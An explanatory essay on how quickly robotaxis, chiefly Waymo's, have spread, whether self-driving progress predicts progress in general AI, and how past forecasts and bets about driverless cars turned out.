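Some skeptics go further and argue, mostly from the companies' behavior, that self-driving is far from solved. In 2018 Waymo announced agreements to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but in August 2025 its commercial fleet had only about 2,000 cars. The skeptics say Waymo would have bought more of the cars in those agreements if the software were ready. Their argument challenges Mowshowitz's view that growth mostly depends on getting enough cars.

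Skeptics also point out that Waymo chooses where its cars drive, so it can avoid streets that are too difficult. They suspect that every new city takes a lot of custom engineering. Most of Waymo's competitors have given up. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units, Argo AI and Cruise shut down, and Apple canceled its car project. Waymo dropped its own self-driving truck program in 2023.

The argument about fleet size has weakened, because Waymo had twice as many cars by October 2026 as in August 2025. The suspicion about custom engineering also looks weaker. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa early in September 2026. Waymo could hardly have opened cities at that rate if each one still required years of special work. It is still unclear how the cars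 will cope with hard weather, but a Denver winter should provide some evidence.

The list of abandoned companies is accurate but harder to interpret. It shows that the work cost more and took longer than investors had expected, which supports the slow view. But it doesn't show that the surviving company has failed, and it's common for most early entrants in a new industry to disappear.

Waymo's growth is the strongest evidence that the technology has not stagnated. Passengers in California's driverless taxis traveled less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and nearly five million in September 2025, according to Our World in Data. Waymo had counted 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, more than a third of them driven in the previous six months.

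Growth has also been slower than Waymo hoped. The company said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In September it was probably giving about 600,000 a week.

### Robotaxis' share of all driving

Ride counts can make a robotaxi service look large or tiny, depending on the comparison. Robotaxis' share of all miles driven is the fairest measure of how far they have replaced human driving.

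Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of December 2025, according to Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026). Subtracting that from the June total leaves 100.6 million for the first half of 2026. This is slightly too high, because Waymo added Atlanta to its count during those months (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026), and Atlanta's 8.6 million miles include some from 2025. Without Atlanta, the figure is 92 million.

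Vehicles of all kinds drove 1,643.6 billion miles on US roads in the same six months, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026). Waymo's share was therefore about 0.006%, or roughly one mile in 16,000. The driverless mileage used here omits Waymo's newest cities and all other companies, but doubling it to allow for them would give only about one mile in 8,000.

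Waymo's share of miles driven is higher in California. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles there from July through September 2026, while all traffic in the state covered about 88 billion miles if it continued at June's rate of 29.5 billion a month.

| Area and period | Waymo's miles | All miles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, January–June 2026 | 100.6 million | 1,644 billion | 0.006% (1 in 16,000) |
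| California, July–September 2026 | 33.3 million | 88 billion | 0.04% (1 in 2,700) |
| California, with a rider aboard | 17.3 million | 88 billion | 0.02% (1 in 5,100) |

The federal figures are only broken down by state, so they give no share for San Francisco. The city's share must be far higher than California's, because most of Waymo's driving in the state is around San Francisco and Los Angeles. Someone who lives in the Mission and sees several Waymo cars a day will naturally overestimate how common they are elsewhere.

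Dimauro reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If each drove about as much as Waymo's cars do today, the fleet would still account for only around 0.03% of US driving.

A small share can grow quickly. Going from 0.006% to 10% takes almost 11 doublings. If Waymo's miles doubled every six months, roughly the pace of its fleet plan, that would take a little over five years. If they doubled once a year, it would take almost 11 years. If they doubled every 21 months, as rides in California recently did, it would take about 19 years. These estimates hold only if growth doesn't slow as the service gets larger, and it has already slowed.

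Such a small share also weakens one of Karpathy's arguments. He told Patel that self-driving is already a case of computers doing human labor and that it has been "business as usual," so he expects the rest of AI to leave economic growth on its old path too. But a technology that does one mile of driving in 16,000 could hardly have affected national growth, whatever its eventual importance, so it isn't evidence for either side about AI's effect on growth.

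### Which causes of delay would apply to software

People who think AI is progressing fast often accept that driverless cars have spread slowly, but blame causes other than the AI, usually starting with the law. Phoenix is a rough test of this explanation, because Arizona requires much less of driverless cars than California does, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020. If permits had been the main obstacle, Waymo should have driven far more driverless miles in Phoenix than in San Francisco. But by June 2026 its cars had driven 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix and 82.4 million in the Bay Area. San Francisco's permits probably delayed service by two or three years, which can't explain most of the time since 2009.

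Money explains more of the slow rollout. Karpathy thinks Waymo had so few cars in 2025 because they weren't economical once the costs of buying, maintaining and operating them were included. Remote workers add to those costs. Waymo's plan to borrow money for another 16,000 cars suggests that its lenders expect the economics to improve, but it doesn't prove that the cars are profitable. The cars also drive many miles without passengers, which will make profit harder.

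Hardware also held the cars back. Patel pointed out that a car's software has to react almost instantly, which limits the size of the model it can run. He guessed that driving models have tens of millions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, far fewer than a large language model has. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, but expected some office work to need quick responses too.

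If these explanations are right, the cars were still slow to spread, but they are a worse guide to software. A company can serve another customer with a language model without building another car. When Patel raised this, Karpathy agreed at once, saying that bits are "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." Patel also argued that self-driving teams had spent years building basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. On this view, giving a current model a new job is more like taking today's Waymo to another city than starting over in 2009. Karpathy was less convinced, because he thought the models still had many gaps.

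He still maintained that failures can do serious harm. A mistake in important software can expose the personal data of millions of people, so he expects such software to need its own march of nines. Of the premises behind the slow view, this one applies best beyond cars, because it doesn't depend on physical hardware or permits. It doesn't cover all software, though, since many programs can fail without doing much harm.

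Figures in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggest how large the difference between software and cars can be. They cite a study that found 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. They caution that most people used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Even the low end of that range is about 80 times robotaxis' share of US driving in 2026. The comparison is crude, because a chatbot usually helps a worker while a robotaxi replaces a driver. People can start using a chatbot before it is reliable enough to work alone because they can check its output, but a passenger in the back seat of a Waymo has no such option.

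## The view that driving says little about AI in general

Karpathy treats driving as a preview of what the rest of AI will go through, but other people think driving is too unusual to preview much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave an extreme version of this view in an August 2023 forum post titled "AGI is easier than robotaxis."

### A race between AGI and robotaxis

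In a post, Kokotajlo asked whether AGI or robotaxis would come first. He would count AGI as achieved when a program could replace any remote worker and beat the best people at every important part of such work. Robotaxis would have to give at least a million fairly normal rides a day without a person watching and ready to take over. He wrote the post in an hour and added a milder version when readers disliked it. He argued that people assume AGI is much harder than self-driving because AGI is more exciting, without thinking through what makes each one difficult.

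Kokotajlo's best argument is that a robotaxi can kill someone at almost any moment, so a company can't let it learn by failing. He compared this to training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, under a rule that ended the project after its tenth loss. Mistakes in most remote work are easier to correct. A programmer can fix a typo in code, and someone who sends an odd message can apologize. He suspected that if cars and people were indestructible and bounced off each other, robotaxis would already be common, because passengers would accept somewhat slower trips for a much lower fare.

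He also thought that cars were limited to small neural networks. He roughly estimated that a network ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of a Tesla and cut its range by 6%, and that one a hundred times larger would not be feasible for at least a decade. A company that wants a larger language model has to buy and connect more chips, but they don't have to fit in a car.

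In 2023, regulation also restricted driverless cars more than AGI. A company needed permission to put a large fleet on the road, while a company that built AGI and connected it to the internet wouldn't have had to report it. AI could also speed up AI research, much of which is programming. Faster research might improve driving software too, but permits and physical limits would still slow the cars down, and Kokotajlo expected any company with such powerful tools to pursue AGI first because it was worth more. Waymo's expansion partly supports his point about permits. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but that it moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

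The argument about mistakes has a weakness, though. Kokotajlo's definition of AGI requires it to replace the worker, and a program that needs a person to check its work hasn't done that. He doesn't explain well why AI would become reliable enough to work alone in an office sooner than on the road.

Kokotajlo himself raised another objection, that remote workers use many more skills than drivers do, so at least one of those skills is probably harder than anything in driving. He replied that by the time AI had learned most of them, it would be speeding up AI research, which would help with the rest. No part of AI research seemed harder to him than driving safely, although in the comments he named two possible exceptions, coming up with new paradigms and judging which experiments are worth running.

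The comments also show how much the comparison depends on what counts as achieving robotaxis or AGI. One reader said robotaxis were already here and AGI was nowhere close. Kokotajlo answered that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was about as close to the old idea of AGI as Waymo's service was to the dream of robotaxis. The reader disagreed, because GPT-4 only answered questions, while a Waymo car took people across town without a driver. Another reader thought money mattered more than difficulty. A robotaxi company loses money while it is small because it must pay for service centers, maintenance and remote staff before it has many riders, whereas a chatbot only has to be worth $20 a month to each subscriber.

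Kokotajlo changed his mind at least once. A reader pointed out that Cruise's total mileage was growing about tenfold a year and would approach a trillion miles by the end of 2027 if the trend continued. Kokotajlo conceded that robotaxis were easier than he had thought and guessed that they might reach a million rides a day in 2025. After Cruise took its driverless cars off the road, press reports said the company had employed 1.5 support workers per car, and he went back to his original view.

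Neither milestone had been reached by early December 2026. Waymo's roughly 600,000 rides a week that September come to about 86,000 a day, or a twelfth of Kokotajlo's million. If rides doubled every year, Waymo alone would reach a million a day in about three and a half years. Other companies' rides would count too, but they would have to outnumber Waymo's by more than ten to one for the total to reach a million today.

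### METR's comparison of driving with other fields

If Kokotajlo is right, AI should improve more slowly at driving than at work done on a computer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has published the closest thing to a measurement of this.

METR usually measures AI systems by their time horizon. Researchers record how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that the horizon for software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to other areas, including science questions, math contests, operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, and driving.

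Driving has no list of tasks to pass or fail, so METR used data from Tesla owners. The website Tesla FSD Tracker combines surveys with data from two apps to estimate how far each version of Full Self-Driving goes between disengagements, which are when the driver takes over. METR discarded versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at a one-hour task.

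The last step converts the average time between takeovers into a 50% horizon. If drivers take over once every *k* minutes on average, and the risk is constant, the chance of going *t* minutes without a takeover is *e*^(−*t*/*k*). That chance falls to one half when *t* is *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. For example, a car that averages 40 miles between takeovers, half in the city and half on the highway, averages an hour between them, so its horizon is about 42 minutes.

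By this measure, Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than the horizons in the other fields.

| Field | Time to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Math contest problems | About 3 months | 16-fold |
| Software and research tasks, from 2024 | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| Software and research tasks, 2019–2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Driving (Tesla) | About 20 months | 1.5-fold |

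AI systems' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer use than on software and reasoning tasks, but they were growing about as fast. Driving was the field where they grew slowly. At that rate, a tenfold cut in takeovers, one of Karpathy's nines, would take about five and a half years, more than twice as long as he remembered it taking at Tesla.

The driving figure is questionable because drivers take over for many reasons besides danger, including impatience and embarrassment. In one set of the tracker's averages, drivers disengaged the system every 31 miles, but made a disengagement they classed as critical only every 464 miles. METR also warned that people may turn the system on only where they expect it to work well.

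These problems distort the horizon more than the growth rate. If drivers always intervened 15 times as often as necessary, the measured horizon would be 15 times too short, but it would still double at the correct rate. The measured growth rate will be wrong if drivers' habits change as the software improves, and they probably do. Owners who trust a new version may try it on harder streets, which would hide some of the improvement, or they may let it make mistakes they used to correct, which would exaggerate the improvement.

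The bigger problem for San Francisco is that METR measured Tesla and couldn't include Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR couldn't tell what that claim meant. So nobody outside Waymo can say whether the driverless cars in San Francisco have improved at Tesla's pace or much faster.

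A 50% success rate is also a poor standard for driving, because passengers would not accept a car that needed rescuing on every other trip. Under METR's assumption of constant risk, requiring 99% success would shrink the 42-minute horizon to about 36 seconds. It would not change the doubling time, because every version's horizon would shrink by the same factor. For software, the trend at an 80% standard looks similar to the trend at 50%, although the horizons are about five times shorter. There is no comparable evidence for standards above 80%. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. So nobody has compared progress in software and driving at close to the reliability that a driverless car needs.

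The driving figure also comes from ordinary roads, while all the others come from benchmarks, which are easy to train for because they are cheap to run and score. Some of the gap in the table may reflect this difference between tests and real use, and a similar record of AI in real offices might also show slower growth than the benchmarks do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do a professional's full day of work.

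By July 2026 people had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* describes the counterexample as extremely quick to verify. A mathematician working on such a problem can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that works, whereas a driverless car has only one attempt at each left turn.

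### How Waymo's software came to resemble other AI

The argument so far has treated driving software and the rest of AI as separate technologies, which they once largely were. Waymo's early cars used many specialized programs, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain as the service grew.

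Early self-driving programmers also decided what the software should record about each object. For a vehicle, that might be its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Any such list leaves out details that matter, like which way a pedestrian's head is turned. Waymo's current software learns from data which details to keep. The company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer."

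Waymo also adopted the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Waymo's researchers similarly divided movement into small pieces, so a model could predict the next piece of a cyclist's path from how everyone on the street had just moved.

This made it possible to test whether driving models improve with size and data as predictably as language models do. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours (about 51 years) of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model used five seconds of a traffic scene to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. The largest model had 118 million parameters, about 130 times as many as the smallest.

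The models' prediction error fell as a power law with training computation, as it does in language models, so each tenfold increase removed about the same fraction of the avoidable error. Making the best use of ten times the computation required about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples.

Baniodeh and colleagues then let the models drive in 30-second simulations among other road users, some of which could react to the car. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much more or much less distance than a human driver had in the same situation. Models trained with more computation failed less often. This was encouraging, since earlier researchers had often found that a model could predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly. But the failure count partly measures how closely a model imitates people, and the tests covered too narrow a range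 of computation to establish a law for driving performance. The error curve also flattened at the top of the range, perhaps because of limits in the data.

Waymo's public summary of the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), was less careful. It says developers can begin to know "with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance, and it extends the result to real roads, although the study's driving tests took place entirely in simulation.

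The study also bears on Kokotajlo's argument about hardware. For a given amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suspect this is because driving needs more spatial reasoning and less stored knowledge, and because a model needs many examples when most driving is just going straight. If so, small networks limit driverless cars less than Kokotajlo supposed. But the result covers only predicting movement and planning a path, and the best model size still grows as companies spend more on training.

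Waymo later brought a general AI model into the system. In 2024 it described a research prototype called EMMA, built on Google's Gemini, which turned camera images directly into a planned path. EMMA handled some confusing scenes well, but it needed a lot of computing power and was poor at judging where things were. The design Waymo later put in its commercial cars still uses the general model, but in a smaller role.

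Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes that design, the Waymo Foundation Model. Its sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings to locate objects precisely, and quickly enough for the car to react when someone steps out from behind a parked van. A vision-language model trained with Gemini interprets the scene as a whole. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the encoder may detect no obstacle, while the vision-language model can indicate that the car should turn around. A world decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

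Waymo trains these components together. When the decoder makes a bad choice in training, the correction passes back through the other components, so they learn to supply more useful information. The resulting models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as "teachers" for smaller "student" models that learn to reproduce their behavior. Language-model developers use the same technique, called distillation. Distillation further weakens the hardware argument, because a car can benefit from a model too large for its onboard computer.

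The simulator has moved even closer to general AI. Driverless car companies usually train their simulators only on their own road recordings, which makes it hard to simulate events their cars have never encountered. Waymo (2026) instead started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that had learned to generate interactive 3D scenes from a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can now request a tornado or an elephant in the road, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo showed many such scenes in its announcement but gave no figures on whether practicing in them improves the cars' driving.

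Almost all of this evidence comes from Waymo, which has reason to present itself as an advanced AI company. But Understanding AI examined Waymo's research papers, interviewed Dolgov, and also concluded that the company's system depends heavily on modern AI and differs less from its rivals' systems than either side admits.

### What remains specific to driving

General models still don't steer Waymo's cars on their own. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning. The cars therefore still depend on lidar, radar and detailed maps, which chatbots don't need.

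A separate onboard program also checks each path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and it can block a path that risks a collision. Driving may be easier for AI than office work in this respect, because a computer can detect that a planned path passes through a truck but has no comparably simple test for a bad legal argument.

Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice president who says that better AI alone isn't enough, told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and that a car can't "hit refresh" afterward. Waymo tried systems that turn raw sensor data directly into steering and found that they didn't meet its safety standard. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that such systems can work, and Tesla is also trying to do without lidar. If one of them ran a large driverless service safely with such a system, much of what now seems specific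 to driving would turn out to be specific to Waymo's approach. But Wayve's published design includes a "safety expert" component, so Waymo's rivals may need some of the additions that Waymo uses.

Driving skill learned in one city also transfers surprisingly poorly to another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on human driving in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in 42% of runs. They then let copies of the model practice against each other on a map of Singapore, with basic facts such as speed limits but no recordings of local drivers, and success rose above 90%. These simulations lasted nine seconds and were far easier than running a service, but they suggest that a new city requires real adaptation and that software can do more of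 it than companies once assumed.

### What carries over to other AI

The shared methods weaken the claim that driving is a separate technology, but they don't affect most of Kokotajlo's argument, which he based on the harm errors can cause, the limits of hardware and the need for permits. Distillation and small efficient models ease the hardware limits, but a car that uses a model related to Gemini can still kill someone and still needs a permit.

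Driving has also borrowed most of its shared technology from other areas of AI, including transformers, Gemini and Genie 3. Better language or video models are therefore a fairly good reason to expect better robotaxis, but better robotaxis are a much weaker reason to expect better language models. Robotics is the most likely exception. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a model could learn to drive partly by watching other road users, with ten miles of watching worth two or three miles of demonstration. If the same holds for robots, it would help their makers, who are short of demonstrations. However, the test wasn't clean, because all the observations came from sensors on Waymo's own cars.

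What Waymo learned about testing probably applies more widely than its rate of progress does. It found that replaying recorded traffic wasn't enough, because recorded drivers don't respond to what the car does. The same problem arises with any AI agent whose actions change its situation, such as one that negotiates by email. Waymo also says that neither simulation nor driving under human supervision can replace experience with nobody at the wheel, because supervisors smooth over problems without noticing them. An office that tests an AI system while staff quietly fix its mistakes may misjudge it in the same way.

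Waymo's method of grading its software is a less certain model for others. Waymo uses an AI "critic" to find bad driving, so that the driving software doesn't evaluate itself. But it builds the driver, the simulator and the critic from the same foundation model, so the same error about the road could appear in all three. Companies that use one language model to check another built on the same base run a similar risk, and they are often less likely than Waymo to discover the error, because a wrong figure in a report is easier to miss than a crash.

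## What forecasters predicted and how their bets came out

Whether robotaxis came to San Francisco quickly or slowly depends partly on what people expected. Many forecasters gave dates for their predictions, a few bet money on them, and most of those dates have passed.

### Company promises

In a March 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving project, said it was "hard to say" how soon the cars would be ready. Moments later he said that his older son was 11 and could get a driver's license in four and a half years, and that "my team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen."

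News reports treated this goal as a schedule. MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self drive cars by 2020* reported that Urmson wanted the technology to be standard on roads within five years, and Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) repeated his remark about his son. His son reached the age for a driver's license in the fall of 2019, when no company had a driverless service that could have replaced one.

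By 2019 Urmson was running another self-driving company, Aurora, and had become more cautious. He told Slate that year, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, that he expected a few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles within five years and thought they would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere. Five years later Waymo had about 300 cars in the San Francisco area alone, so he was right about the near term.

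Other executives had named firmer dates. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuums, keeps a chart of 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true, even late (Brooks 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). Ford, for example, had aimed for 2021. Ford and Volkswagen spent $3.6 billion on their joint venture, Argo AI, before closing it (Brooks 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*).

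Elon Musk made the boldest prediction. At a Tesla investor event on April 22, 2019, he said he felt "very confident" that the company would have robotaxis the following year (CBS News, *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*, 2019). Big Think (2019) quotes him as adding, "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road," though not everywhere, because some regulators wouldn't have approved them. According to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, he expected the software to have all its features by the end of 2019, and expected that nobody would need to touch the wheel or look out of the window by the second quarter of 2020. Tesla planned to reach a million robotaxis by letting owners add their own cars to a ride-hailing app, so a shortage of vehicles can't explain why the prediction failed.

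Two weeks after the event, Brooks proposed counting the Tesla taxis that, on December 31, 2020, carried paying passengers to destinations of their choice, on ordinary streets, with no safety driver. "My prediction: zero," he wrote, in a post quoted in *This year, let's talk electric, not driverless* (2021). The investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat the cars if there were a million of them, and Brooks agreed to join him. The count was zero, and at the start of 2023 Brooks believed it still was.

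Musk has done little better with shorter deadlines. In July 2025 he expected robotaxis to be available to half the US population by the end of the year. *Tesla-Chef Elon Musk kann seine Versprechen nicht einlösen* (2026), a German financial report from September 2026, judged that Tesla could hardly be further from that target. In October 2025 he forecast 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year. In November he spoke of doubling the fleet, which Brooks calculated would bring it to about 60. According to Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), by July 2026 the service had spread from Austin to only a handful of other cities.

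Musk's newest forecast is that Teslas will drive unsupervised everywhere on Earth in 2027 (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Given his earlier missed forecasts, his stated 99% confidence is very weak evidence that this one will come true.

### Paul Christiano's bets on ten cities

Executives have cars and shares to sell, so the dates they announce are poor evidence of what informed people believed. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, had no such product to sell. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone disagreed with him. Christiano (2023) recounts in *Self driving car bets* that he put the chance at 60% in April 2016 and below 50%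 by 2018.

At the deadline he counted one clear success, Phoenix, and conceded. But he disputes the common story that experts had been wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he had talked to thought 50% was too high, and three people who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He blames the story on company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. Brooks's chart suggests that other executives were too optimistic as well. Both accounts may be right, since the people building the cars could have been more cautious than the people announcing them.

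Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, when its *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. The other six were Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*. Christiano had allowed about seven and a half years for service to reach ten cities, but it took ten years.

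Christiano had put 40% on the outcome that occurred, while a skeptic who gave him a 10% chance of winning the bet had put 90% on it. The outcome therefore favors the skeptic by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to have the better model should now give the skeptic about a 69% chance. The dozen bets don't strengthen this evidence, because they all depended on the same event.

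Christiano thinks he should have said 30 to 40%, partly because he had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject. But he considers 10% about as unreasonable as 60%. By 2023 the technology and the rules were advanced enough that somewhat better software, or no pandemic, might have changed the date a lot.

When a reader asked him for a new forecast, he gave a median of two and a half years for ten of the 50 largest US cities, or roughly January 2026. That was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, since he had changed the number within a minute of posting it and told readers to judge its stability by that.

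### Rodney Brooks's predictions from 2018

Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has graded them every year since. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. These are safe predictions for a pessimist, because they would all have been right if robotaxis had never arrived.

He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. He expected a broader service to reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. He thought no major city would have a service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" before 2032.

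Brooks's dates for the spread of the service have held up. Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in 2026, a year after the earliest date he had allowed. In August 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared the 50-city prediction safe because Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo had 15 by the end of October, but it would still have to more than triple that number in 14 months. The 2021 date is harder to judge because Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, but in the suburbs, which may not count as a major city.

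Brooks's 2032 prediction looks wrong. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had described, eight years early. He doesn't score it as a miss, because people help the cars remotely and companies had promised cars that would drive themselves. He has a point about the promises. He also complains that Waymo rarely drops him right at his house.

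But he doesn't apply this standard consistently. For the 50-city prediction, he agreed to count services that use remote help. If they count, his 2032 prediction was eight years too late. If they don't, nobody has yet opened even the limited service he thought possible from 2021.

Brooks also seems to have gotten the order of events wrong. His dates allowed for driverless taxis in 50 cities, with marked stops like bus stops, four years before a taxi could take people wherever they wanted in even one. He expected some major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizable area by 2031 so that driverless cars could operate freely there. But Waymo already offered nearly door-to-door service among San Francisco's human drivers when it operated in only three cities. Brooks was fairly accurate about how slowly the service would spread, but he badly underestimated what the cars would be able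 to do.

### A bet on Level 5

The programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack made a bet in 2022 that is still open. Carmack bet that Level 5 cars would be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by January 1, 2030. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Atwood took the other side because he thought everyone was underestimating the difficulty. The loser will give $10,000, perhaps adjusted for inflation, to a charity the winner chooses.

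The bet's terms define major cities as the ten most populous in the United States, so San Francisco doesn't count. By September 2026 Waymo served six of the ten: Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas. But the bet also requires a car that handles all driving under all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, and in January 2026 Brooks observed that no company claimed to have one. If Level 4 were enough, Carmack would have a strong claim to have won already.

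| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, March 2015 | His son won't get a license (a goal) | Fall 2019 | Missed |
| Christiano, early 2016 | Ride-hailing in ten US cities, at even odds | July 2023 | Missed; reached February 2026 |
| Ford, by 2017 | Self-driving cars on the market | 2021 | Missed |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Not in ten major US cities before 2025 | 2025 | Correct |
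| Brooks, January 2018 | Not in 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028 | 2028 | Open, probably correct |
| Brooks, January 2018 | No free choice of stops in a major city before 2032 | 2032 | Wrong, if remote help is allowed |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Missed; there were none |
| Brooks, May 2019 | No Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Correct |
| Urmson, 2019 | Hundreds or thousands of driverless vehicles | 2024 | Correct |
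| Carmack, 2022 | Level 5 cars in major US cities | January 1, 2030 | Open |
| Christiano, mid-2023 | Ten of the 50 largest US cities (median) | About January 2026 | Reached about February 2026 |
| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, late 2026 | Unsupervised Teslas everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | Open |

### How definitions settle the date

Several of these results depend on what counts as a robotaxi service. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader named eight cities where Cruise was operating or seemed about to. Counting them would have brought the total close to the ten cities in the bet. Others objected that riders in San Francisco had to join a waitlist, and that Cruise offered many of them rides only from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. in half the city.

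Counting cities is also complicated. Waymo treats the whole Bay Area as one of its ten metropolitan areas. Christiano's revised forecast counts only the 50 largest US cities. That rules out Orlando but adds San José, which Waymo serves as part of the Bay Area, so the total is still ten. However, Waymo at first admitted only invited riders in the four cities it added in February, so a strict judge would choose a later date.

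Even a carefully worded question can be ambiguous. *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, required that anyone be able to register and ruled out remote human drivers. Waymo's remote workers suggest paths but don't steer, so a judge could reasonably decide either way on whether they count as drivers.

San Francisco has met two of three common definitions, two years apart.

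| Definition | Date met in San Francisco |
|---|---|
| **Limited service:** members of the public can pay for a ride with nobody at the wheel, in some areas at some hours | June 2022 (Cruise) |
| **Open service:** anyone can pay for such a ride, at any hour, throughout the city | June 2024 (Waymo) |
| **Unaided driving:** the car drives in all conditions and never needs human help | Not met |

A prediction that San Francisco would have robotaxis by the end of 2023 would have been right if it meant limited service, but wrong if it meant service open to everyone. Unaided driving still looks some way off, since Waymo's cars rely on help from people and can't currently use freeways.

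### Whether late cars discredit forecasts of general AI

People who doubt that artificial general intelligence is near often cite driverless cars, which the industry promised for 2020, as a reason to add years to AI companies' forecasts. How many years to add depends heavily on whose driverless car forecast is used. Christiano's ten cities took about 1.3 times as long as he had allowed. Urmson's goal is still unmet after 2.6 times as long as he allowed, and Musk's million robotaxis have not arrived after about 4.5 times as long. Applied to a prediction of general AI in three years, these ratios would give four years, at least eight, or at least 13.

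People also chose driving as an example because it was late. Christiano doubts that driving is easy, though the example seems fair to those who think it is an easy task that AI should have mastered long before engineering or science. Evolution made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so these skills feel simple but may be as hard for a machine as a scientist's work. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox.

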